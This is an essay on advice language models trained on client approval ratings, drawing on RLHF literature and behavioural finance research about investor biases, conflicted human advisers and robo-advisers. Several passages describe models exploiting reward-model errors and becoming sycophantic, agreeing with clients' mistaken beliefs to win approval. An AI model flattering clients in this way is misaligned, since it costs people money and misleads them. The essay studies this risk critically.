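# When User Approval Diverges from User Welfare: Investment Advice Models Trained on Client Feedback

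## How advice models learn from clients, and what counts as a client's welfare

An advice model is a language model that recommends or discusses decisions that a person, the client, then makes. Developers train such models partly on human feedback. People compare or rate the model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they liked more common. Feedback from people without expertise in the subject is called lay feedback, and it may be unreliable for investment advice. Economists have documented many mistakes that ordinary investors make, and clients who make them may give high ratings to advice that costs them money. A model trained on those ratings may learn to give such advice.

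Suppose a client with $10,000 to invest for retirement gets two fund recommendations and rates them equally. The funds hold the same shares, but one charges higher fees, so it returns 5% a year after fees while the other returns 6%. After 30 years, the $10,000 becomes about $57,400 in the cheaper fund and about $43,200 in the more expensive one. The higher fees cost the client about a quarter of what they could have had, but ratings given on the day of the advice don't reflect that loss.

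The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, warns investors about the same effect. In its *Updated Investor Bulletin* on fees, $100,000 growing at 4% a year for 20 years ends up nearly $30,000 lower with a 1% annual fee than with a 0.25% one. The fee takes money out of the account each year, and the client also loses whatever that money would have earned.

### From ratings to a trained model

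The usual way to train a model on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) still treats that recipe as the standard one. The recipe starts from a model that developers have already taught, with written examples, to answer questions instead of just continuing a text, and it then has three steps.

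First, people compare answers. Ouyang and colleagues had their labellers rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Second, the developers fit a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. They adjust it until it tends to score the answers people preferred above the ones they rejected. Third, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards the kind of answer that scores well.

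In the third step the reward model replaces the human raters, but it predicts their preferences imperfectly. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on labellers whose rankings had not been used in training, the models picked the preferred answer about 70% of the time. The labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so much of that shortfall probably reflects real disagreement. Developers can also vary how strongly they train the language model towards high scores. Under enough of this optimisation pressure, the model starts to exploit the reward model's errors, so Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

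The training procedure uses only the rater's opinion of an answer at the time of rating. Early in the project, Ouyang and colleagues had trained labellers with written instructions mark whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the answer. A client rating a fund recommendation has to make a similar guess about the coming decades.

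### Paid annotators and clients

The choice of raters makes a considerable difference. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as labellers, selected them with a screening test, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. They acknowledged that the result reflected the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly these labellers and the researchers themselves. They also noted that the labellers could misread what the user wanted because they had not written the prompts.

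Clients who rate answers to their own questions remove that weakness. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better, and many applications put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, regard users as the best judges of answers to their own queries, since users often know more about the subject than a hired annotator does. But they worry that users will be careless, because nobody pays them to read both answers before clicking. They propose generating the two answers with models of different strength and measuring how often each user prefers the stronger model's answer. A user who clicks at random will prefer it about half the time, and an attentive user will prefer it more often. The developer then keeps only the attentive users' labels.

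The claim about users seems right for many questions. A programmer knows what the program was supposed to do, and anyone can tell whether a reply addressed the question they had in mind. The claim is much less convincing for investment advice, which clients often seek because they cannot judge investments well themselves. Cai and Li's filter would not help, because it detects people who are not trying, not people who are sincerely mistaken. A client who reads both answers carefully and prefers the one that recommends last year's best-performing fund can still side with the stronger model on most other questions and pass as attentive.

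Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who wrote a prompt should also rate the answers. The concern is sycophancy, or endorsing what the user believes or wants to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. An outside annotator has no personal reason to prefer an answer that calls the client's favourite share a good buy.

Companies publish little about the mix of feedback they train on, so it is hard to say how much client ratings count in the training of current models. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models, some applications use their in-app comparisons only for evaluation, and developers now take many judgements from other models instead of from people. Developers could easily train an advice model mainly on its own clients' ratings, since the rating buttons are already in place, but we can't assume that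 every financial chatbot already works this way.

### Approval, welfare and four senses of "interest"

Approval is how favourably clients judge advice when they receive it, as shown by a rating, a choice between two answers or continued use. Welfare is how well a client's life goes, judged by the client's own informed aims. In investing, costs, risk and wealth measure part of welfare.

There is some evidence that user approval and user welfare diverge in ordinary use of AI assistants. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. An automated classifier picked out conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and these drew a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. The finding is limited because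 each rating covered a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. The differences between types of harm are more suggestive. Approval was well below average when the transcript showed that a user had acted on the assistant's words against their own values, often with signs of regret, but above average when the user had adopted a false belief, apparently without noticing. The second case resembles that of a client who pays an excessive annual fee without noticing.

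The phrase "in the client's interest" can refer to what clients say they want, what they choose, what they would choose if informed, or what happens to their wealth, so it does not settle what the model should aim at. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, separates several such targets for AI systems in general, and *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) observes that the AI literature often confuses them. These targets can differ widely in retirement saving, and Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) collect much of the evidence in *How are Preferences Revealed?*.

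What clients do can differ from what they say. At one company that Beshears and colleagues discuss, two-thirds of the employees who answered a survey said they were saving too little. A third of those employees planned to raise their contributions within two months, but almost none did.

Economists call the preferences implied by a person's behaviour revealed preferences, and these can depend on details that have little to do with the person's aims. At four companies where new employees had to sign up for the retirement plan, between 25% and 43% belonged to it six months after joining. When the companies instead enrolled new employees automatically and let them opt out, between 86% and 96% belonged at six months. It is hard to treat either range as a measure of how many employees wanted to be in the plan.

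A client's informed preferences, meaning what they would choose if informed, may differ from their actual choices. In surveys, workers on average rated their own employer's shares as less risky than a diversified fund. Someone who puts all their retirement savings into those shares is acting on that belief, and might well choose otherwise without it. Nobody observes informed preferences directly, and giving clients a leaflet doesn't produce them, since Beshears and colleagues report that short doses of education, including simplified fee disclosures and workplace seminars, barely changed what people chose. Gabriel adds that a fully informed person can still have self-destructive aims, so even a perfect estimate of informed preferences would not guarantee a good outcome.

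Finally, wealth is easy to measure, but it depends partly on luck. A client who invests everything in one company and gets rich has still made a bad decision, and an adviser who talked them out of it would still have given good advice.

A rating is closest to what clients say, because a client who clicks on the better-sounding answer has not yet bought or risked anything. Few researchers now defend even actual choices as a sufficient target. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus against relying on revealed preferences alone, because they may be misinformed or harmful, or may reflect low expectations that a person has become resigned to. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) takes a position that seems about right for advice: preferences carry information about a person's values and can serve as a proxy for them, but they are not themselves the target.

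### Why wealth alone is not welfare

Training the model on expected wealth instead of approval would serve many clients badly. Someone five years from retirement may accept a lower expected return to avoid a loss they'd have no time to recover from. Another client pays off a mortgage early, although shares would probably earn more, and sleeps better. A third refuses to own tobacco companies. None of these people has made an error, but a model that maximised wealth would advise against all three choices. The accounts of well-being that Gabriel describes as most widespread include health, security, autonomy and social relationships, and money is at best a means to these.

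In their worked example of how an economist might estimate people's true interests, Beshears and colleagues respect attitudes to risk but set aside impatience. If forced to choose, they would leave consumers alone rather than have a paternalist government. But their preferred model is a doctor, who knows more than the patient and gives advice the patient may ignore.

Respecting a client's own aims makes bad advice harder to identify, however, because almost any loss can be explained as a preference. The client in the more expensive fund might like the brand or enjoy the quarterly newsletter. A test of whether client approval leads to bad advice therefore needs cases where no such explanation is plausible.

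### Why investing is a good test

Investing provides more of these cases than most subjects people seek advice on. An outsider can often tell, without asking the client, that one investment option serves the client worse. When Sharma and colleagues studied conversations about relationships or health, by contrast, they usually could not see what happened afterwards and had to rate the potential for harm from the transcript.

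Fees are the simplest measure. Funds that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, hold essentially the same portfolio, yet Beshears and colleagues cite research in which their fees differ by a factor of about ten, with no difference in service to explain it. An investor who pays 2% a year for an index fund appears to be overpaying, but Egan (2014), in *Brokers vs. Retail Investors*, argues that nobody can establish this without seeing every characteristic of the fund, and some investors may have a retirement plan that excludes the cheaper provider. High fees for the same portfolio are therefore strong, though not quite conclusive, evidence of a bad deal.

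Diversification is a second measure of a client's welfare. A client who holds shares in only one company bears the risk that it fails, and markets do not generally pay investors extra for a risk they could remove by diversifying. Employees of Enron, WorldCom and Global Crossing held much of their retirement savings in their employers' shares and lost it when the companies went bankrupt. A portfolio's concentration can be observed before any loss occurs, but it needs some interpretation because the client may hold other assets that the adviser cannot see.

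The cleanest measure of client welfare is whether the client bought a dominated product, one that leaves the buyer worse off than an available alternative in every possible outcome. In an example Egan found, JPMorgan Chase issued two one-year notes on 30 June 2008, both tied to Microsoft's share price. They cost the same, and both would repay the buyer in full unless Microsoft's shares closed below $22.68, in which case the buyer would receive 35.27 Microsoft shares for every $1,000 invested. The only difference for the buyer was that one note paid 11.25% interest and the other 9%, so the first paid $22.50 more per $1,000 whatever happened to Microsoft. Investors bought more than ten times as much of the 9% note.

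Egan observed over 100 such dominated and superior notes issued in the United States between 2008 and 2012. Where both versions were on sale, investors as a group bought 16% more of the worse one, and buying the better one would have raised their risk-adjusted return by 1.6% on average. Neither attitudes to risk nor ethical aims can explain these purchases, since the two notes carried the same risk and referred to the same company. The purchases are weaker evidence about what clients would approve of if they saw both notes, because brokers sold them and most buyers probably never learned that the better one existed. JPMorgan paid brokers a commission of 3.09% on the worse Microsoft note and 2.15% on the better. *Brokers versus Retail Investors* (Egan, 2019), the published version of the study, reports that brokers typically earned twice as much for selling the dominated product. Whether clients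 know about the better note hardly matters for judging an advice model, because a model that recommends the 9% note when the 11.25% note is available has given bad advice, however pleased the client is with it.

Measures like these let researchers test whether a model trained on client approval acquires its clients' biases, without relying on the clients' own opinions. The model might acquire a general bias and recommend recent winners to everyone. Or it might become sycophantic and support whatever each client already believes, which would harm clients with bad ideas but not those with good ones.

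A reward model fitted to thousands of ratings should average out most of clients' random errors, but errors that lean in the same direction will remain and look like a genuine preference. Beshears and colleagues make the same distinction about choices. They argue that the average of many people's decisions is evidence of what serves those people only when their mistakes roughly cancel out, and they doubt that this holds for employees who buy their employer's shares.

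## Investor biases, and why human advisers often leave them uncorrected

Economists have found that ordinary investors tend to overlook fees, buy what has recently gone up, trade too often and hold on to losing shares, and that a minority keep too much of their money in too few companies. These mistakes are common enough that they could tilt clients' ratings of advice in one direction. But the researchers studied what people did with money and did not ask them to rate advice, so we can only infer how these investors would rate an adviser. That inference is not always safe, since someone who pays high fees out of ignorance might be glad to hear about a cheaper fund.

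### Fees and past returns

S&P 500 funds differ in little except their fees. In *Why Does the Law of One Price Fail?*, Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2010) asked 730 people to divide a hypothetical $10,000 among four real S&P 500 funds. The participants were Harvard staff, Harvard college students and Wharton MBA students, and all three groups knew more about finance than the typical American investor. They had the funds' prospectuses and as much time as they wanted. Their pay depended partly on how their portfolios later performed, and a staff member who chose the most expensive portfolio ended up $94 worse off than one who chose the cheapest.

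The best choice in the experiment was to put everything into the cheapest fund, but almost nobody did. Better customer service might in principle make up for a fund's higher fees, but the researchers handled the investments themselves, so participants received no service from any fund. With only the prospectuses to help them, the staff paid on average 2.01 percentage points more in fees than they needed to, the college students 1.22 and the MBA students 1.12. Most of the excess came from sales fees charged only at purchase, so it would not recur every year.

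To test whether participants simply couldn't find the fees in a long document, Choi and colleagues gave some of them a one-page summary. The summary helped, but 81% of the MBA students and 90% of the staff and college students who got it still paid more than the minimum. Some of the staff instead got a page explaining that all S&P 500 funds try to match the same index, and the fees they paid fell only modestly.

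Another page listed each fund's average annual return over the longest period in its prospectus, usually since the fund had opened. The researchers had picked funds so that the expensive ones showed higher past returns, and the differences came almost entirely from the dates the averages covered. In the set that students saw, the two expensive funds had opened in 1997 and the two cheap ones in October 1998. Students who got the page put more money into the fund with the highest past return, which was one of the expensive ones, despite a printed warning that past performance is no guarantee. This is return chasing, or buying an investment because it has risen. The staff did not react to the page, probably because they had already looked up the figures themselves. In an earlier version of the paper, Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2005) report similar results for a choice among four actively managed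 funds.

In the real market, neglecting fees costs investors a large share of what they pay in fees but little of their wealth, at least in index funds. Choi and colleagues calculate that retail investors in S&P 500 funds paid $206 million more in annual expenses in 2007 than they would have paid in the cheapest fund without a sales charge. That was 58% of their annual expenses but only 0.12% of the money they had invested.

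A client who invests like this would probably prefer a recommendation for a fund with an impressive record to an answer that starts with a table of fees. Neglect of fees may be one of the easier biases to correct without annoying the client, though. The participants who paid the most were less confident that they had chosen well, and they thought they were more likely to change their portfolio on professional advice. An adviser can tell such a client that another fund holds the same shares for less without contradicting anything the client feels strongly about. Return chasing is probably harder to correct, because the client has a reason for wanting the fund and the adviser has to explain why that reason is bad.

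### Trading too much and selling the wrong shares

*Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (Barber and Odean, 2000) examined 66,465 households with accounts at a large discount broker between 1991 and 1996. The market returned 17.9% a year, while the average household earned 16.4% and the households that traded most earned 11.4%. The average household replaced three-quarters of its portfolio every year. At these rates of return, $10,000 would grow over six years to about $26,900 in the market, $24,900 for the average household and $19,100 for the households that traded most.

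Heavy traders may differ from other people in more than how often they trade, so the comparison does not prove that each of them would have matched the market by not trading. Barber and Odean still describe the gap as a penalty for active trading, and they suggest that people trade so much because they are overconfident. Overconfident clients would probably give high ratings to an adviser who treats their hunches as sound and offers a new idea every week. Advice to do nothing would often serve them better, but few of them seem likely to give it a thumbs-up.

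Investors also tend to sell shares that have gained and keep those that have lost, which economists call the disposition effect. Odean (1998), in *Are Investors Reluctant to Realize Their Losses?*, looked for it in a discount broker's records from January 1987 to December 1993. A simple count of sales would mislead, because in a rising market people own more winners than losers and will sell more of them. Odean therefore reconstructed each account's holdings day by day. An unsold share counted as a paper gain if its price stayed above the investor's average purchase price all day, and as a paper loss if it stayed below. This allowed Odean to compare two proportions:

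- proportion of gains realised = gains sold ÷ (gains sold + paper gains)
- proportion of losses realised = losses sold ÷ (losses sold + paper losses)

Investors in the 10,000 accounts that Odean studied strongly preferred to sell winners over losers. *Disposition to Keep Losses and Cut Winners*, a summary of the study on the trading website EarnForex, gives the proportions sold as 14.8% for gains and 9.8% for losses, which would make investors about one and a half times as likely to sell a given winner as a given loser. December was an exception, because many investors sell losing shares then to reduce their tax.

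Tax rules make selling winners and keeping losers expensive. Suppose an investor needs cash and has two holdings worth $5,000 each, one up by $1,000 and the other down by $1,000. If the tax on gains is 15%, selling the winner costs $150, while selling the loser can save $150 of tax on gains made elsewhere. Part of that $300 difference is only timing, since the investor will owe tax on the winner whenever they sell it. Odean found nothing in the shares' later performance to make up for the cost. Rebalancing and avoiding the higher cost of trading low-priced shares did not fully explain the pattern either.

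Economists still disagree about why investors sell winning shares more readily than losing ones. In *Are Investors Really Reluctant to Realize their Losses?*, Ben-David and Hirshleifer (2011) find no clear sign in trading records that a dislike of selling at a loss explains it. Whatever the reason, a client whose shares have fallen would probably rather hear that they are likely to recover than that it is time to sell.

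### Too much money in too few companies

Researchers usually struggle to measure underdiversification, or holding too few or too similar assets, because a brokerage account shows only part of what a household owns. But Sweden used to tax wealth, so its government recorded the shares and funds that each household owned outside certain pension accounts. *Down or Out* (Calvet, Campbell and Sodini, 2007) used these records for 1999 to 2002 to examine diversification in a random sample of 100,000 households.

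They compared each household's portfolio with a mixture of cash and a broad share index that carried the same risk. The difference in expected return is the household's return loss:

return loss = S × σ − μ

Here σ is the volatility of the household's portfolio, or how widely its returns vary, and μ is the portfolio's expected return above that of cash. S is the benchmark index's Sharpe ratio, which is its expected return above that of cash divided by its volatility. The main benchmark was a world share index protected against currency movements, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.452. The typical household's shares and funds had a volatility of 19.5% a year. An efficient portfolio with that volatility would have an expected return of 0.452 × 19.5%, or 8.8%, above that of cash. The typical household could expect about a third less, a loss of 2.9 percentage points a year.

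Most households also held a lot of cash, which reduced the loss on their savings as a whole. The median loss was 1.17% a year, or $131, but one household in twenty lost 5% a year or more, and one in ten lost at least $1,190. Households that took the most unnecessary risk tended to hold a few volatile shares directly instead of through funds. Almost half of the people who owned individual shares owned Ericsson, the telecommunications company.

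These estimates depend on the benchmark. Popular Swedish funds did not protect investors against currency movements, and when Calvet and colleagues used a world index without that protection, the median loss fell to 0.30% a year, or $33. The typical household did slightly better than the Swedish share index. Calvet and colleagues also inferred expected returns from a standard model of asset prices because they had too few years of data to measure them directly. Underdiversification therefore seems to be a serious problem for some households and a minor one for most.

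A client with most of their savings in Ericsson would probably give a high rating to an answer that praised Ericsson. Most clients have no such attachment, so their combined ratings may not favour concentrated portfolios in general. But a model that learned from those ratings to agree with each client's existing view could still do considerable harm to the few clients who hold such portfolios.

### Whether the biases persist

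The brokerage records end in 1996, the Swedish data in 2002 and the fee experiment in 2007. Many investors now trade through phone apps without paying commission, which makes each trade cheaper but also makes it easier to trade on impulse. The underlying tendencies probably persist, but the old estimates of their strength may be too high or too low for app users.

There is newer evidence that people struggle with fees. In an online experiment, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026, *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*) asked participants to set up a savings plan and choose between two funds that tracked the same invented index. One charged less for each purchase and the other took a smaller share of the final value. For illustration, suppose a client invests $100 a month. A fund that charges $1 per purchase and 4% at the end leaves 99 × 0.96, or about $95 before any growth, while a fund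 that charges $3 and 1% leaves 97 × 0.99, or about $96. Growth is the same for both, so the second fund is worth more whatever the index does. When a chatbot recommended the better fund, the share of participants who chose it was 23.6 percentage points higher than among those who had no advice, so at least that share must have been choosing the worse fund without help. The task was deliberately difficult, though, and the results are not direct evidence about trading apps.

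### Three causes of bad human advice

A good financial adviser would correct these mistakes. But clients who dislike the advice can take their money elsewhere, which makes human advisers the nearest precedent for a model that learns from client approval. The precedent is imperfect because advisers also have other reasons to give bad advice. In their research review *Demand-side and Supply-side Constraints in the Market for Financial Advice*, Reuter and Schoar (2024) argue that economists have focused too much on conflicts of interest and too little on everything else that can go wrong with advice.

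An adviser might recommend a poor fund because it pays a commission, because the adviser sincerely believes it is good, or because the client wants it and would be unhappy to be advised against it. Only the third reason, pandering, is a precedent for training a model on client approval. A commission is more like a company's instruction to its chatbot to promote certain products, and a sincere mistake is more like an error that a model picked up from its initial training text.

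It is often hard to tell why advisers leave a bias uncorrected. For example, Reuter and Schoar report that investors in funds sold by brokers lose more through badly timed buying and selling than investors who buy funds directly. Brokers evidently do little to restrain return chasing, but they may be giving clients what they want or may believe in it themselves.

Still, advisers should behave differently depending on the cause. If commissions are to blame, advisers should favor products that pay them more, whatever the client believes. If advisers are sincerely mistaken, they should make the same mistakes with their own money. If they pander, they should tell different clients different things, and should agree with a client even when disagreeing would pay better.

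### Commissions

In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) tested how advisers respond to biased clients by sending them trained auditors posing as customers. They randomly assigned each auditor a situation. Some claimed to have put everything into their employer's shares. Others claimed to chase funds with high recent returns, or to hold a diversified portfolio of cheap index funds. A control group claimed to hold certificates of deposit, a kind of fixed-term bank deposit, and said they wanted to take more risk for higher returns.

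Advisers can earn fees by moving a customer out of an employer's shares, and again each time a customer switches funds. As Reuter and Schoar describe the results, advisers corrected mistakes only when the correction would bring in fees. They encouraged the return chasers, and they tried to move the customers with cheap index funds, who had made no mistake, into more expensive, actively managed ones.

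Commissions explain the study's findings better than the common interpretation that advisers tell clients what they want to hear. Encouraging return chasing fits both explanations, since advisers may do it to pander or to earn fees. Their response to customers with index funds is more informative. An adviser who wanted only to please these customers would have praised their portfolio, but the advisers criticized it. Reuter and Schoar see a good deal of catering to clients in the study, and suggest that advisers may have wanted to win a new customer's trust at the first meeting. But when pleasing the customer conflicted with earning fees, advisers seem to have put fees first.

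Greubel and colleagues isolated the effect of pay more cleanly. In one version of their experiment, other participants acted as advisers, and a random draw decided which of the two funds would earn them a commission. Investors whose advisers earned a commission on the worse fund were significantly less likely to choose the better one than investors with no advice. Neither the advisers' opinions nor their clients' can explain this, because the draw was random. Most of these advisers had no training in finance, but the result matches what the auditors found among professionals.

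Clients seem slow to notice this kind of bad advice. Reuter and Schoar describe a study by Hoechle, Ruenzi and colleagues (2017) of a Swiss bank and 1,095 of its clients who had made at least one trade at an adviser's suggestion. The 4,297 trades that advisers suggested performed worse than the 13,133 that the same clients made on their own, yet the clients kept accepting suggestions. A later study of the same bank found that the suggested trades earned the bank higher profits. But the advice also made portfolios more diversified and weakened the disposition effect. So an adviser can correct some of a client's biases and keep their business while still leaving them with lower returns.

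### Sincere mistakes

Many advisers seem to believe in the advice they give. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), whose findings Reuter and Schoar summarise, studied the personal portfolios of Canadian advisers and their clients. The advisers bought the same sort of expensive, actively managed funds for themselves. They traded as much as their clients, diversified as little and underperformed by as much.

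The advisers' portfolios kept underperforming after they left the industry, when they no longer had clients to impress. This is good evidence that their mistakes were sincere, and that they had not held bad funds just to make clients trust their recommendations. It also suggests that abolishing commissions alone would leave much of the bad advice in place. Commissions may still do harm, since the companies that pay them may also influence what advisers learn about investing.

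Other evidence from Canada bears on pandering. Foerster and colleagues (2017) studied data from four large advisory firms with more than 10,000 advisers and 800,000 clients. The adviser's identity explained much more of the differences in how much clients held in shares, and how much they kept in Canada, than the client's risk tolerance, financial knowledge, time horizon, income, wealth and occupation combined. An adviser at the 75th percentile put 20 percentage points more of clients' portfolios into risky assets than one at the 25th. The results were similar for clients who had changed adviser for reasons that probably had nothing to do with their own preferences.

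These advisers gave roughly the same advice to everyone, which is hard to reconcile with widespread pandering. But this offers limited reassurance about language models, for two reasons. First, the client characteristics did not include opinions about particular investments, so advisers may have indulged those opinions without the study detecting it. Second, tailoring advice takes time, whether the aim is to meet clients' needs or to flatter their opinions, and an adviser with many clients may not have that time. A language model can adapt its answer to each client in almost no extra time.

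### Pandering and trust

The main theory of why a trusted adviser would pander is the "money doctors" model of Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2015). In the model, many people are too nervous to buy shares alone, and investing with someone they trust makes the risk feel smaller. Clients will pay for that peace of mind, and a cheaper adviser they don't know is a poor substitute, so a trusted adviser can charge more than the service costs to provide.

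In the model, advisers pander when clients have mistaken expectations. A client who is too optimistic about technology shares will pay more for a trusted adviser's help in buying them than for help in buying government bonds, so the adviser earns most by offering technology shares. The adviser has this incentive even without payments from a fund company and without sharing the client's optimism. Training an advice model on client ratings is similar, because the reward also depends on what the client thinks at the time.

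To identify pandering in practice, researchers need cases in which advisers agree with clients at some cost to themselves. Reuter and Schoar describe one from India, where Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017) sent auditors to buy life insurance. The agents tended to recommend whatever paid the highest commission. But they also went along with customers' mistaken beliefs about insurance, even when talking the customer out of them would have earned a higher commission. An agent who argues with a customer risks losing the sale, and these agents apparently preferred a smaller commission to that risk. Some may have been sincere, since a survey of 32 agents suggested that they themselves had mistaken beliefs about which kind of policy was better value. Even so, this is the clearest human precedent for the problem with training on approval, although it comes from a single market.

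There is less evidence on whether clients punish advisers who disagree with them. Reuter and Schoar say that researchers know little about how clients revise their opinion of an adviser. The studies they cite suggest that clients' response to advice depends on things other than its quality. Stolper and Walter (2018) studied a German savings bank that assigned clients to advisers at random, and found that men were more likely to follow recommendations from male advisers and from advisers close to their own age. In an Australian experiment, Agnew and colleagues (2018) found that an adviser who gave good advice on an easy topic at a first meeting could make clients more likely to follow conflicted advice later. Clients' approval of advice they can judge may therefore carry over to advice they cannot judge.

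Bhattacharya and colleagues (2012), whose work Greubel and colleagues cite, found limited take-up of unbiased advice. Good advisers therefore can't count on winning clients simply by being unbiased. The finding is not direct evidence of pandering, because people who never ask for advice can't dislike it. The clients who would gain most from unbiased advice may be the least likely to look for it. Reuter and Schoar report a survey experiment among Americans aged 50 and over in which people with higher financial literacy were more interested in professional advice and less interested in "free" advice from someone likely to receive payments from fund companies.

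### What clients would have done alone

Bad advice may still be better than none. The behavioural-science organisation ideas42 took part in the audit study and summarised it in *Redefining Suitable Financial Advice* (2018), which puts the cost of conflicted advice to Americans at $17 billion a year, with individual clients' returns about 1% lower on average. Reuter and Schoar argue that such comparisons can mislead because many clients would not have bought a low-cost index fund on their own. Judging whether an adviser harmed a client requires knowing what the client would have done without the adviser.

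A nervous client, left alone, might keep everything in cash at 2% a year. If a trusted adviser persuades them to buy shares with an expected return of 7% and charges 2%, they can expect to earn 5%. That is less than they could expect from a cheap share fund, but 3 percentage points a year more than from cash, in return for taking more risk. Clients in the money doctors model gain in this way, as long as the fee isn't too high.

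Some evidence fits this account. Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker (2018) found that after the financier Bernard Madoff's fraud came to light in 2008, people in the American communities most exposed to it were more likely to move money from investment advisers to bank savings accounts. Losing trust in advisers seems to have led people to take less risk. What such people lose may be limited, though. Calvet and colleagues estimate from the Swedish data that the cost of staying out of shares and funds falls by almost half if they assume these people would have invested badly. Advisers can also help people invest better. Two studies of Dutch households that Reuter and Schoar discuss found that people with advisers were better diversified than most people who invested alone.

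The best test comes from Chalmers and Reuter's (2020) study of a retirement plan for employees of Oregon's public universities. One of the plan's providers let employees meet brokers in person. Chalmers and Reuter used age, salary, education and other characteristics to predict who would want a broker, then compared employees who used one with similar employees who didn't. Those with brokers paid higher fees and took much more market risk. Their portfolios' betas were about 0.5 higher, so a 10% rise or fall in the market would move their portfolios by about 5 percentage points more. Many of those without brokers had left their money in the plan's default option, a money market fund, which is safe but has a low expected return.

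The plan later removed the brokers for new employees and offered them target-date funds, which shift automatically from shares to bonds as retirement approaches. The kinds of employee who had chosen brokers now tended to choose these funds. Chalmers and Reuter found that target-date funds carried similar market risk to the portfolios of brokers' clients of the same age and earned significantly higher risk-adjusted returns after fees. Brokers may have helped clients who would otherwise have stayed in the money market fund, but they had little to offer someone who could get a target-date fund instead.

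## What robo-advisers did for their clients' portfolios

Target-date funds follow a simple rule, whatever their investors think of the market. A robo-adviser is software that follows a more detailed rule, using a client's answers to a questionnaire to set a portfolio and often to manage it. Its designers take the rule mostly from portfolio theory and don't adjust it to clients' ratings. This makes robo-advisers a useful comparison for models trained on approval, although clients still decide whether to sign up, follow the advice and stay.

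### From questionnaire to portfolio

At the German bank studied in *Robo-advisers and Investor Behavior* (Loos, Ma and colleagues, 2024), clients of the robo-adviser answer only four questions: whether they will invest a lump sum or save regularly, how much, for how long, and at what level of risk. The software then looks up a mix of assets for those answers. Clients who accept more risk or invest for longer generally get a larger proportion of shares.

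Next, the software fills each part of the mix with funds. The German bank's clients first choose exchange-traded funds (which usually track an index), actively managed funds, or both. The software then suggests funds, listing the cheapest first and without favoring the parent bank's own. Clients can accept the suggestions or replace them.

Many robo-advisers also keep the portfolio close to its target mix of assets. *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising* (Rossi and Utkus, 2024) describes a service from the American fund company Vanguard that puts each client on one of five "glide paths", or schedules for changing that mix over time. The software checks the portfolio every quarter and trades if the mix has drifted far from the target. Suppose a client with a target of 60% shares has $6,000 in shares and $4,000 in bonds, and the shares rise by 30% while the bonds stay flat.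 Shares now make up 66% of the portfolio, so the software sells $720 of them to get back to 60%, whereas a return chaser would probably have bought more.

The rule stays the same even if a client dislikes that sale, whereas a model trained on ratings might learn from the same reaction to stop recommending such sales. Clients can still influence a robo-adviser through the questionnaire, for instance by overstating their tolerance for risk after a good year. The company's interests can also affect the rule. *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2025) examined a large American service whose clients held 97% of their money in the provider's own products, though these were mostly cheap index funds.

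### A portfolio optimiser in India

D’Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2018), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising*, studied a tool that an Indian brokerage introduced in July 2015. It dealt in individual shares, and it only recommended trades, which the client could carry out with one click. It started from the shares the client already owned, could add up to 15 frequently traded ones, and by default looked for the mix with the highest Sharpe ratio, which for several shares depends on how they move together:

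Sharpe ratio = Σ wᵢμᵢ ÷ √(Σ Σ wᵢwⱼσᵢⱼ)

Here wᵢ is the fraction of the portfolio in share i, μᵢ is that share's expected return above cash, and σᵢⱼ measures how much shares i and j move together. The fractions must add up to one, and none can be negative. Suppose two shares move independently, and each has an expected return of 8% above cash and a volatility of 30%. A portfolio split equally between them has the same expected return but a volatility of 21%, which raises the Sharpe ratio from 0.27 to 0.38.

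Clients who had owned one or two stocks before using a robo-adviser roughly doubled the number they held, and their portfolios became less volatile and earned better returns. Clients who already owned more than ten stocks ended up with slightly fewer. They also traded more and paid more in trading fees, but their returns did not improve.

The disposition effect weakened among users as a whole. Before they used the tool, the proportion of gains they realised exceeded the proportion of losses by about 2 percentage points, and afterwards the gap was about 30% smaller. Part of the reduction may be mechanical, because the tool's own trades don't favour selling winners. D’Acunto and colleagues also report a tiny reduction in return chasing, though the average client had shown no sign of return chasing beforehand.

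People who try such a tool may be about to change their habits anyway. To deal with this, D'Acunto and colleagues used days when the brokerage had its human advisers phone clients to promote the tool. They compared clients who answered and used it during the call with clients the advisers tried but failed to reach that day. The biases still declined, and clients with few shares still bought more, but volatility no longer fell. The comparison also leaves out clients who answered and declined, so it still compares willing users with a group that includes both willing and unwilling clients. The published version, *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2019), continues to report lower volatility and better returns for clients who had been poorly diversified.

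The tool may have had its own bias. It estimated its inputs from only three years of prices, and D'Acunto and colleagues think it probably gave too much weight to shares that had recently risen a lot. A fixed rule keeps out the client's biases but can still contain those of its designers or its data.

### A German bank

Loos and colleagues had records for all 11,145 people who used the German bank's robo-adviser between its launch in 2014 and October 2017. About 4,500 of them were already customers, so the researchers could compare each person's investments before and after they joined. They controlled for fixed differences between clients and for changes that affected everyone in a given month.

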